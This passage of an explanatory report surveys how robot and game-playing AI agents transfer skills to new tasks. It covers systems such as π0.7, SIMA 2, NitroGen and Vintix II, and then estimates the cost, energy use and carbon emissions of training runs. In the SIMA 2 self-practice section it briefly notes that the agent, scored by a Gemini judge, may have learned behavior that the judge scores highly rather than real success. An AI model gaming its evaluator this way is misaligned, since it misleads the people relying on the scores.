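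They argue that this matters little in practice, because a model that combines familiar pieces in a new way still does a new task without the user collecting data for it. That is fair for the user of a working robot, but it matters more to anyone who wants to predict which tasks will work next. A robot that recombines known movements should manage many new kitchen tasks, but it may fail at one that requires a movement it has never made, however simple the instruction. The theory of transfer predicts the same failure when a new task needs a feature that no training task used.

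Ai and colleagues tested directly whether variety in the training data helps with new tasks. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a randomly chosen fifth, so both versions had the same amount of data. On short new tasks, the version trained without the most diverse data did much worse than both the other version and the full model.

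This result is an important addition to Toyota's experiments, which couldn't separate variety from quantity, but it isn't quite conclusive. The most diverse fifth may also have contained the recordings most similar to the test tasks, so removing it could hurt performance even if variety itself had no value. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could remove only the recordings closest to each test task.

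### Language models that direct robots

A general language model already has a rough idea of how to toast a bagel, because people have often written about it. To do the task, it also needs a way to turn that knowledge into movement. Bagherieh and colleagues found that such models could beat trained robot policies, which suggests that this step doesn't have to involve any robot training. Two papers from late 2026 develop the idea in different ways.

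Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Show-Harness*, give a vision-language model a small vocabulary of named actions. It can move the robot's hand one step in a given direction, turn it, or open or close the gripper. A short program for each robot, called an interpreter, converts the chosen action into motion. For a movement, it calculates the hand's new target position as

x_new = x + σ R d

where x is the present target, d is the direction the model chose, σ is the step size, and R converts the direction into the robot's own coordinates. If the model chooses "left" and the step size is 2 cm, the target moves 2 cm to the left. The interpreter blocks any step that would leave the permitted area. After each action the model receives new images and chooses again, and it can take larger steps, or several at once, while the target is still far away. Using a different robot requires a new interpreter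 but no new training.

Leading commercial models controlled robots this way without any fine-tuning, and they outperformed other systems that use a language model to direct the robot. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned small models of around 2 billion parameters to use the same vocabulary, which took only a few GPU-hours. The fine-tuned models handled new situations better than the vision-language-action models in the comparison. However, this approach is probably slower and produces less smooth motion. π0.7 can generate a second of continuous motion in a fraction of a second, whereas a large model that chooses one small step at a time would struggle with a moving sleeve or a swinging door.

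In *Alignment Drives Reuse*, Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026) have the language model write short programs from a library of skills, such as picking up an object. The programs can check whether a grasp succeeded before continuing. Each skill describes what to do in terms that apply to every robot, and an adapter translates it for a particular body. The system, UniCraft, learns by revising the library. When attempts fail, a language model looks for a common cause and proposes a change to the code. UniCraft keeps a change meant to raise success rates only if it helps in at least one of the checked cases and hurts in none.

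UniCraft practised 180 simulated tasks with six kinds of robot, without demonstrations and without changing the weights of any model. On situations and tasks it hadn't practised, success rose between the first and third rounds of practice, by amounts that depended on the language model in charge:

| Set of simulated tasks | Rise in success on unpractised cases |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 9 to 28 points |
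| RoboTwin 2.0 | 10.8 to 13.3 points |
| RoboCasa365 | 3.1 to 14.4 points |

The finished library also worked on four new kinds of robot. This transfer is unusual because it carries over readable code instead of weights. It fits Drexler's picture of general ability as a collection of services at least as well as it fits the idea of one network that does everything. A skill can run on a new robot only if somebody has written an adapter with the commands it needs.

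For both systems, it is hard to say what counts as new. A language model's training text almost certainly describes the household tasks in these tests, so only the movements are new. But for someone who wants a robot to do an unfamiliar job, that text may supply knowledge that the robot data lack.

### Where Gemini Robotics stands

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system from July 2026 that combines the two approaches. A reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model controls the body. The reasoning model does what a person did when coaching π0.7. A smaller version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new two-armed body within hours, but this is faster learning rather than zero-shot transfer because it still needs examples, typically fewer than 200.

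Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, advertises a variety of tasks that the model can complete without having trained on them. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model's success rates with a simple two-fingered gripper ranged from 74% for picking up and placing objects to 90% for precise insertion, but were below 50% for several tasks with a five-fingered hand.

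Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026. One model controls everything from table-top arms to whole humanoids, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks. Depending on the type of task, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Some individual gains were larger. The technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists three of them:

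| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

In a pilot at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the production line needed. The reasoning model tracked the job while 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. If that rate applies to each bracket, a robot that handles 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong. 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials it ran or how fast the line was moving.

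These results show that 2.5 is much more reliable than an older model, and they include one of the few tests of a general robot model on a working production line. They don't directly measure zero-shot transfer, because they don't separate tasks 2.5 trained on from tasks it didn't. Google DeepMind has so far released 2.5 only to its robotics partners, so most outside researchers can't yet test zero-shot transfer themselves.

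## Does skill in many games and simulations carry over to new ones?

Skill learned in many games carries over to new ones, but mostly to games that look and play like those in training. The evidence comes mainly from three agents, which were tested in different ways. NitroGen learned from videos of more than 1,000 games, then trained further on each new game. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, attempted tasks in games it had not trained on. Vintix II learned simulated control problems, such as driving a car or heating a building, and adapted to new ones using examples in its context.

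Games and simulators are better suited than robots to testing whether skills carry over. One game can supply hundreds of tasks, software can often score them, and thousands of attempts take little human work. Researchers can also keep a whole game out of training and then test the model on it. This is a much stricter test than a new task in a familiar game, because the pictures, menus and rules are all new.

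### Why Atari skills stayed put

After Atari games became a standard test for AI agents in 2013, the best-known game-playing agents learned one game each. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that early agents trained from scratch largely failed outside the settings they had trained in. Training on many games together didn't solve this. Gato learned Atari boxing better without pretraining than with it, and JAT barely improved in unseen environments even after fine-tuning.

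Atari games give a network little to reuse. They share a joystick and a button, but the same movement steers a paddle in one game and a submarine in another, and the objects look different in each, so a network that can follow the ball in Pong has learned almost nothing that helps in a maze. Modern 3D games have more in common. In most of them, the player walks with one set of controls, looks around with another, picks things up, fights and opens menus.

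### Videos that show the controller

Most videos of people playing games don't record which buttons the player pressed, so an agent can't imitate the player directly. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of videos in which the player had added a picture of a controller that lights up with each press. Software located the controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then read the buttons and joysticks. On recordings with known inputs, the network read the buttons with 96% accuracy. Its joystick readings were less exact, with an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

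The researchers hid the controller picture during training so that the agent couldn't copy the player's inputs from the screen. They also dropped stretches in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because an agent trained on all the video did nothing too often. That left 40,000 hours of video. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each, so they supply at least three-eighths of the data. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the total.

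NitroGen has 500 million parameters and sees one frame at a time. It uses flow matching, like π0.7, to produce the next 16 actions. Each action sets 16 buttons and 4 joystick values, in the same format for every game. NitroGen takes no instructions and can't plan far ahead, so the researchers tested it on tasks where the opening picture makes it clear what to do. Their software stops the game's clock while the network computes, which removes the time limit that kept Gato small.

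### Two held-out games

To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of NitroGen's pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on recordings of that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same compute. They did this for a roguelike (a dungeon game, here seen from above at an angle) and a 3D action role-playing game. They report gains as relative increases in the share of tasks completed.

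| Held-out game | Comparison | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D role-playing game | Combat, 30 hours of data | 52% |
| 3D role-playing game | Navigation, 30 hours of data | 25% |
| 3D role-playing game | Tasks particular to the game, 30 hours of data | 5% |

If the network trained from scratch completed 40% of its tasks, a relative gain of 10% would raise this to 44%, and a gain of 52% to about 61%. Gains were larger in the kind of game most common in the training data, and in the activities that such games share. Pretraining barely helped with tasks that depended on rules found only in the new game.

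This is evidence of faster learning, since both networks trained on the new game. The smaller gains may also be partly due to luck. Magne and colleagues made 15 attempts per game when they scored the pretrained model on familiar games. If they made a similar number here, two equally good networks could easily differ by 30 percentage points, far more than the 4-point gain in the example. The 52% gain in combat would also be uncertain, though it makes sense that combat and navigation gained more than game-specific tasks.

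### A language model at the controls

SIMA 2 tests zero-shot transfer. The agent's core is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. It receives video of the game and an instruction, and writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It gets no information from the game that a human player wouldn't see.

Google DeepMind fine-tuned SIMA 2 mostly on recordings of people playing, labelled with instructions. These recordings contain no reasoning or conversation, so a larger Gemini model added some, following a small set of good examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. They trained SIMA 2 in seven commercial games, such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research simulators. In these environments, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor,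 SIMA 1, and came close to the success rate of experienced human players.

The researchers held out two games for testing: Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 completed tasks in two. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

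Beginners find these tasks hard too. People who had read instructions on the controls but had never played the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player, but they warn against making too much of the comparison. People tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly. People also stopped being beginners after two or three tasks, while SIMA 2 can't improve in the same way during play because it has only a short memory of what it has done.

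Knowledge from text wasn't enough to play the games. Without the game training, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 1, which had game training but no Gemini, could hardly do anything in new games. These results suggest that an agent needs both knowledge from text and game training, but they don't prove it, because SIMA 2 also had different training data and an added stage of reinforcement learning. The Gemini scores are from 2025, and the best language models have since solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although those games are turn-based, so they don't require quick reactions.

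Learning to play games also made the model worse at other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on AIME mathematics problems and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions. Google DeepMind considers these losses modest. They would probably have been larger if the researchers hadn't mixed some of Gemini's original training data with the game recordings, but the drop of almost a fifth on the science questions is still clear negative transfer.

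### Learning a new game by practice

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. *SIMA 2* describes a cycle that uses two more Gemini models:

1. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that the agent could probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
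4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them at first and at all of them by the end. Its average score passed that of people with several hours' experience of the game. But Gemini awarded these scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned behavior that Gemini scores highly. The researchers had checked the scoring against human preferences on only a small set of videos.

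A second experiment gives firmer evidence because its result doesn't depend on Gemini's assessment. After practising tasks set by Gemini, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions through the early stages of ASKA and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it had before the practice. By then, however, ASKA was no longer a new game to SIMA 2. Practice allowed it to learn the game without recorded demonstrations, building on its initial, patchy skill.

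The researchers also tested whether practice in some worlds helps in others. They used Genie 3, a model that generates realistic interactive scenes from a description. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more, and then did better on most tasks in natural scenes. The tasks were similar even though the scenery was very different. Finding a lollipop in a sweet shop and finding a red mushroom in a wood both involve looking around for an object and walking to it.

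### Adapting from context

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *VINTIX II*, trained a network with 928 million parameters on 209 simulated control tasks from 10 domains, and held out 46 more. Like GPT-3 with a list of translated words, the network adapts to a task from its context, without any change to its weights. The context C is a set of moments from the task, each consisting of an observation, the action taken and the reward that followed. Given a new observation o, the network estimates

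p(a* | o, C)

where a* is the action an expert would take. The researchers made the training data by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert's actions and recording what happened. For each moment they also recorded what the expert would have done, so the network could learn the right action from a context full of mistakes.

The rewards help the network identify its task. Suppose a robot arm must either lock or unlock a door, with equal probability. Turning the handle left earns a reward 90% of the time if the task is to unlock and 10% of the time if it is to lock. After one rewarded left turn, the probability of "unlock" is 0.9, and after two it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The network should then stop hedging between the two tasks. Consistent with this, Polubarov and colleagues found that as they gave the network more examples, its possible actions for a given observation narrowed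 from a wide spread to a tight cluster.

In one test, the network's context began empty and filled up with its own attempts. In the other, the context contained 2,500 moments from expert demonstrations. A score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the expert.

| Domain | How the held-out tasks differ from training | Own attempts | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | New road layouts | 1.02 | 1.02 |
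| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | Changed gravity and viscosity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ControlGym (physical systems) | Other aircraft and cable systems, and a new equation | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Industrial Benchmark (plant control) | Higher settings of one parameter | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Same types of building in a different climate | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| CityLearn (energy use) | Different months of the year | 0.78 | 0.78 |
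| Kinetix (physics puzzles) | New puzzles | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | New jobs for the arm | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| HumEnv (humanoid movement) | New poses and movements | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | New jobs for the hands | −0.43 | 0.07 |

The 46 unseen tasks include two quite different kinds of test, and the network mostly passed the easier kind. Nearly all of the six domains with high scores tested variations on a training task, while the other four required the agent to do something different. Demonstrations raised the scores a lot in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, but in Bi-DexHands only to about the level of random actions.

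Some failures also don't show up in the averages, because the researchers left out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With demonstrations, the network matched or nearly matched the expert on three of the five new Meta-World tasks but scored zero on the other two. When it had to learn from its own attempts, it scored −4.5 on the new ControlGym equation, far worse than acting at random, yet the ControlGym average was 0.99.

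The network's main weakness seems to be learning from its own attempts. Even on some Meta-World tasks it had trained on, such as pushing a coffee cup, it scored about zero with an empty context and 1.0 with demonstrations. It could do the task but couldn't identify which task it was supposed to do. Polubarov and colleagues also conclude that such models still have a limited ability to explore.

### Whether the other domains helped

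Polubarov and colleagues then trained separate networks on single domains, each with the same size and settings as the joint network and the same amount of data from its domain. This is a good test of whether one domain helps another, because the joint network has no extra data from the domain being tested and must also use its weights for nine other domains. The table gives scores on held-out tasks with demonstrations.

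| Domain | Trained on this domain alone | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Industrial Benchmark | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| SinerGym | 0.97 | 0.96 |

(SinerGym's joint score was 0.92 in the main comparison, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.)

In 2024, Gallouédec and colleagues knew of no work that showed transfer between very different domains, and the Meta-World result is some of the first evidence for it. But with only five held-out tasks, a large improvement on one could explain the whole difference. Joint training also raised Meta-World scores with an empty context from 0.65 to 0.85 on tasks seen in training. That average covers 45 tasks, so it depends less on any one of them.

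Heating a warehouse seems to have little in common with closing a box with a robot arm, so the network more likely learned from the other domains how to use its context, which every domain requires. The joint network also trained for longer overall, so its shared part had more training in using context. Comparing it with a network trained on ten times as many Meta-World tasks would help show whether the variety of domains mattered.

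### Why these agents mostly imitate

NitroGen and Vintix II learn only by imitation, and SIMA 2 learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. An agent that learned everything by trial and error wouldn't need recordings, but reinforcement learning on many tasks at once is hard to keep stable.

One reason is that tasks use very different scoring scales. In the data for Vintix II, an expert scores about 300,000 at making a simulated humanoid stand up, and 1 in a Kinetix puzzle. Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate the value of each situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. If the estimates are 10% too low in both tasks, the errors are 30,000 and 0.1. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so the humanoid task's gradient on the shared weights is about 300,000 times as large. This is an extreme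 case of unequal loss sizes, a separate problem from gradient conflict.

Developers can multiply each task's rewards by a fixed number, as Polubarov and colleagues did when preparing their data. But the right number can change as the agent learns. On ControlGym's new equation, random actions score about −6.3 million and the expert about −2,100, roughly 3,000 times closer to zero. A factor that suits an untrained agent's scores would shrink an expert's remaining errors to almost nothing.

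Value estimates can also become unstable because the network learns them partly from its own guesses. The target for the present situation is the reward just received plus a slightly reduced estimate of the next situation's value. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and estimates the value of situation A as w and of situation B as 2w. A always leads to B, and the reduction factor is 0.99. There are no rewards, so the true values are zero. But if w starts at 1, the target for A is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Training on A therefore raises w, which raises the estimate for B and the next target for A. If each update moves w a tenth of the way to its target, w passes 100 within 50 updates.

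Training on what happens after B would normally correct the error. But when many tasks share weights, an update for one task can change the estimates for all the others, and therefore their targets, which gives errors more chances to compound. Imitation avoids this because its targets are recorded actions, which stay fixed. SIMA 2's later reinforcement learning avoids much of the problem of scale because most of its rewards are for completing a task or answering correctly, whichever game it is playing.

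Imitation requires an expert to imitate. For the Kinetix puzzles, Polubarov and colleagues first trained general agents by reinforcement learning on randomly generated puzzles, for 1 to 3 billion steps. They then fine-tuned a copy for each puzzle and trained Vintix II on the copies' recordings. The general agents were a useful starting point, but the researchers still trained specialists before training the single model, much as DeepMind had done for Gato.

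### Controls, appearance and language

An agent can reuse a skill directly only if the new game accepts the same actions. Vintix II has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same format. One of the held-out tasks, in which two robot hands pass an object, has a format that no training task used, so the network could not attempt it and the researchers recorded a score of zero. NitroGen's single controller format avoids this problem, but it excludes games that need a keyboard.

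*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent that uses only key presses, clicks and mouse movements, so it can operate almost any computer program. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, the agent did no better in Minecraft than agents with higher-level commands such as "drag" or "double-click". But using the same controls everywhere let the developers combine data from many games and other software. After training on more than 500 billion tokens, the agent succeeded about twice as often as the best earlier Minecraft specialist. It also performed nearly as well as first-time human players in unfamiliar 3D browser games.

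Basic controls create very repetitive data, because a player who walks forward for a few seconds holds down the same key for dozens of time steps. In ByteDance's recordings, over 90% of actions repeated the one before. The developers therefore halved an action's weight in the loss with each repetition:

weight = (1/2)^(k−1)

where k is the number of steps in a row with that action, including the present one. Ten steps of walking forward then have a total weight of about 2 instead of 10, and the jump that follows has a weight of 1. Unlike NitroGen's filter, this keeps the moments when a player does nothing, which matters in games where waiting is sometimes the right move.

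An agent needs to recognise what it sees in a new game, even if the controls are familiar. SIMA 1 used a keyboard and mouse too, and had learned to walk to campfires in other games. But it struggled to find one in ASKA, where campfires look different. SIMA 2 noticed something in the distance that might be a campfire, went to check and confirmed that it was. Google DeepMind suspects that Minecraft's blocky graphics also contributed to SIMA 1's poor results in that game.

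Language helps an agent with game-specific rules, which NitroGen found hardest to transfer. In The Gunk, another game SIMA 2 hadn't trained on, the player clears slime with a suction device that works unlike anything in the training games. SIMA 2 read the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" and inferred that it had to hold down the mouse button. With a person giving instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. It could also follow instructions in French or Chinese, although all its game training was in English.

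The ability to read is less useful in combat. Combat was one of SIMA 2's weakest skills even in familiar games, partly because it requires fast, precise movements. Yet combat was where NitroGen gained most from pretraining, which used no language. Knowing what to do in a new game and doing it quickly enough seem to transfer from different kinds of data.

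## What do large training runs cost in money, energy and carbon?

Repeating Gato's training computation on chips rented at recent prices would cost between about $4,500 and $21,000. The final training run of a frontier language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers usually spend several times that amount on the work leading up to it. Carbon emissions don't follow spending closely, because generating the same amount of electricity can emit ten times as much carbon dioxide in one country as in another.

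### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. For a transformer, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the network processes in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more. Running the finished model takes only the first two, or about a third as many operations per token as training.

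Gato had 1.18 billion parameters and trained for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That makes 524 billion tokens, and

6 × 1.18 billion × 524 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10^21 operations.

The rule counts a token every time the network processes it, so repeated data take as much compute as new data. In a mixture-of-experts network, N includes only the parameters used to process each token.

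Frontier language models use far more computation than Gato. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, a limit about 27,000 times Gato's total. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other training after pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

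### From operations to dollars

To convert operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, work out how many hours of chip time a run needs and multiply by the rental price:

cost = C / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip hour

Denain and Wu, who published this analysis with the research group Epoch AI, use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 989 trillion operations per second. They assume a training run achieves 15% to 35% of that speed, a share called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. They also assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip hour.

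At 25% utilisation, Gato's training would take about 4,200 chip hours, or $8,300 at $2 an hour. The table applies the same method to three other runs. Noor is an Arabic language model from the United Arab Emirates, and its largest version has 13 billion parameters.

| Run | Operations | Chip hours at 25% utilisation | Cost across the full range of assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 3.7 × 10^21 | 4,200 | $4,500 to $21,000 |
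| Noor, largest version | 1.2 × 10^22 | 13,000 | $14,000 to $66,000 |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 350,000 | $380,000 to $1.8 million |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 112 million | $120 million to $560 million |

These are the costs of repeating the arithmetic on H800s, and the developers of the older models paid more for each operation. The formula also uses the same cost for every operation, but reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because much of the time goes to generating answers. If a tenth of a run's operations were reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation and the rest ran at 25%, the run would cost 40% more than if all of it ran at 25%.

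Small experiments are cheap by comparison. The 10,051 GPU hours of mixed training in *To Mix or To Merge* would cost between $15,000 and $30,000 at these prices.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper while the largest runs don't

Matching an existing model gets cheaper every year because better training methods need fewer operations to reach the same ability and better chips perform each operation for less money. Ho, Denain and colleagues (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025) placed models and tests on a single scale of ability and estimated that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. At $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, its cost would fall from $225 million to about $6 million.

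An older report from CNAS, an American think tank, projected a slower decline. Better methods and hardware together would cut the cost of training a model to a given level about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

The largest runs have become more expensive because developers have used these savings to build more capable models instead of spending less. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's estimates to chart the record cost of a training run over time. By July 2026 that record was about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023, adjusted for inflation, so it had roughly doubled every year. If spending doubles in a year while methods become six times as efficient, the new model would have cost 12 times as much as the previous one if trained with the older methods.

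Anthropic's disclosure suggests that methods have recently mattered more than the size of the run. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He also said progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its compute totals may be lower than is typical.

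### Experiments, unreleased models and staff

The final run produces the released model. Before it, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data with other models, and trains some models it never releases. Jobs also fail, and chips sit idle between experiments. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) spending on compute went to final runs.

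| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public, but the cost of the final runs is an outside estimate for all three companies. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. These are all shares of spending. Experiments make up a smaller share of the computation because they use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

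These costs help explain how abilities get cheaper. Finding a better method requires paying for experiments, but a company that learns the method from a competitor can skip many of them. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

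Final runs seem to be a small part of compute spending at Anthropic, too. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on R&D, with less than a third going to serve customers. A run of 10^26 operations at $225 million would be about 5% of the at least $4.45 billion spent on R&D, though Anthropic trains several models in six months and its contract prices may differ from those assumed here.

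Total compute spending has also grown much faster than the cost of the largest run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 90 times the 2023 rate, while the cost of the industry's most expensive run rose about tenfold.

Staff used to be a larger part of the cost. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing individual frontier models, R&D staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. In *Compute accounts for the majority of expenses of AI companies*, Emberson and Edelman (2026) found that staff made up less than 25% of all spending at three AI companies. The results aren't directly comparable, because the later one includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic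 spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for R&D.

Energy is a small part of the cost because the machines are expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. Paying twice as much for cleaner electricity would raise the cost of developing a model by 2–6%.

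### From chip hours to carbon

The usual estimate of a training run's emissions is

emissions = chip hours × power per chip × overhead × grid intensity

Overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by its computers' use, and is always above 1 because of cooling and losses in power distribution. Grid intensity is the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour of electricity, with other greenhouse gases counted as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

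Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, published enough detail to follow one run from start to finish. For the 13-billion-parameter model:

1. Training on 150 billion tokens takes 6 × 13 billion × 150 billion = 1.17 × 10^22 operations.
2. The developers' Nvidia A100 chips each completed about 100 trillion useful operations per second, so the run took about 32,500 chip hours.
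3. Each chip has a rated power of 400 watts, and its share of the server's ordinary processors adds 70. At 470 watts, the run used 15.3 megawatt-hours (MWh).
4. The data centre's overhead was 1.5, which brings the total to 22.9 MWh.
5. Electricity in the United Arab Emirates released about 600 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the run emitted 13.7 tonnes.

With French electricity, at 56 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same run would have emitted 1.3 tonnes.

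The Noor project, which trained four models, emitted an estimated 36.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Training the final models caused 65% of this, and storing data, mostly multilingual web pages on servers in Bahrain, caused 12%. Another 18% came from four scientists flying three round trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi. Early experiments caused 4%, partly because the developers ran most of them in Luxembourg, where electricity emitted a tenth as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as in the Emirates. Lakim and colleagues calculate that the project would have emitted 14.9 tonnes if the developers had done the computing in France, and that the flights would have caused 42% of that.

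Step 3, like most estimates, uses the manufacturer's rated power, which is close to the most a chip can draw. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) compared rated power with measurements of servers that each held eight Nvidia H100 chips. Even during demanding training, the servers drew on average no more than 76% of their rated 10.2 kilowatts. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27–37%, while a model that accounted for how hard the chips were working was off by about 11%. If Noor's older servers also drew 76% of their rated power, the run would have emitted about 10.4 tonnes instead of 13.7.

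The same method gives a rough figure for a frontier run. At 25% utilisation, 10^26 operations take 112 million hours on H100s, which have the same peak speed as H800s. If the hardware draws 76% of its rated power and the data centre has an overhead of 1.1, as Google has reported for its own, the run would use about 120 gigawatt-hours. At the world average grid intensity of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour given by Lakim and colleagues, it would emit about 57,000 tonnes. On the same assumptions, Gato's training would emit about 2.1 tonnes, as much as one of the Noor team's three trips.

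### Reported footprints and outside estimates

Few developers publish footprints for their models, and most of the best-known figures are outsiders' estimates. The table includes figures collected in *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) and *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026). It also includes figures for Noor and for xAI's model Grok 4.

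| Model | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor, largest version | 22.9 | 13.7 | Developers |
| BLOOM | 433 | 24.7 to 50.5 | Developers |
| OPT | 324 | about 75 | Outsiders, from disclosed data |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 552 | Outsiders |
| Falcon 180B | – | about 1,200 | Outsiders |
| GPT-4 | 7,200 | 3,088 | Outsiders |
| Grok 4 | 310,000 | 72,816 or about 154,000 | Outsiders |

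GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, are almost the same size, but training GPT-3 emitted an estimated 552 tonnes of carbon, about 18 times BLOOM's 30 tonnes, with data-centre overhead included in both figures. Most of the gap comes from the electricity grids, which emitted 429 grams per kilowatt-hour for GPT-3 and 57 for BLOOM. GPT-3 also used more electricity. Its 1,287 MWh must include overhead, because multiplying that figure by the grid intensity gives the full 552 tonnes. Adding overhead to BLOOM's 433 MWh, at a factor of 1.2, gives about 520 MWh, or two-fifths of GPT-3's use. BLOOM's highest estimate, 50.5 tonnes, also includes manufacturing the equipment and the power it used while idle.

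A developer's own figure may be an estimate. Noor's is based on chip hours and rated power, and Newkirk and colleagues note that Meta estimates the emissions of its open Llama models the same way. Such an estimate is still far better than an outsider's, because the developer knows how many hours the chips ran and where.

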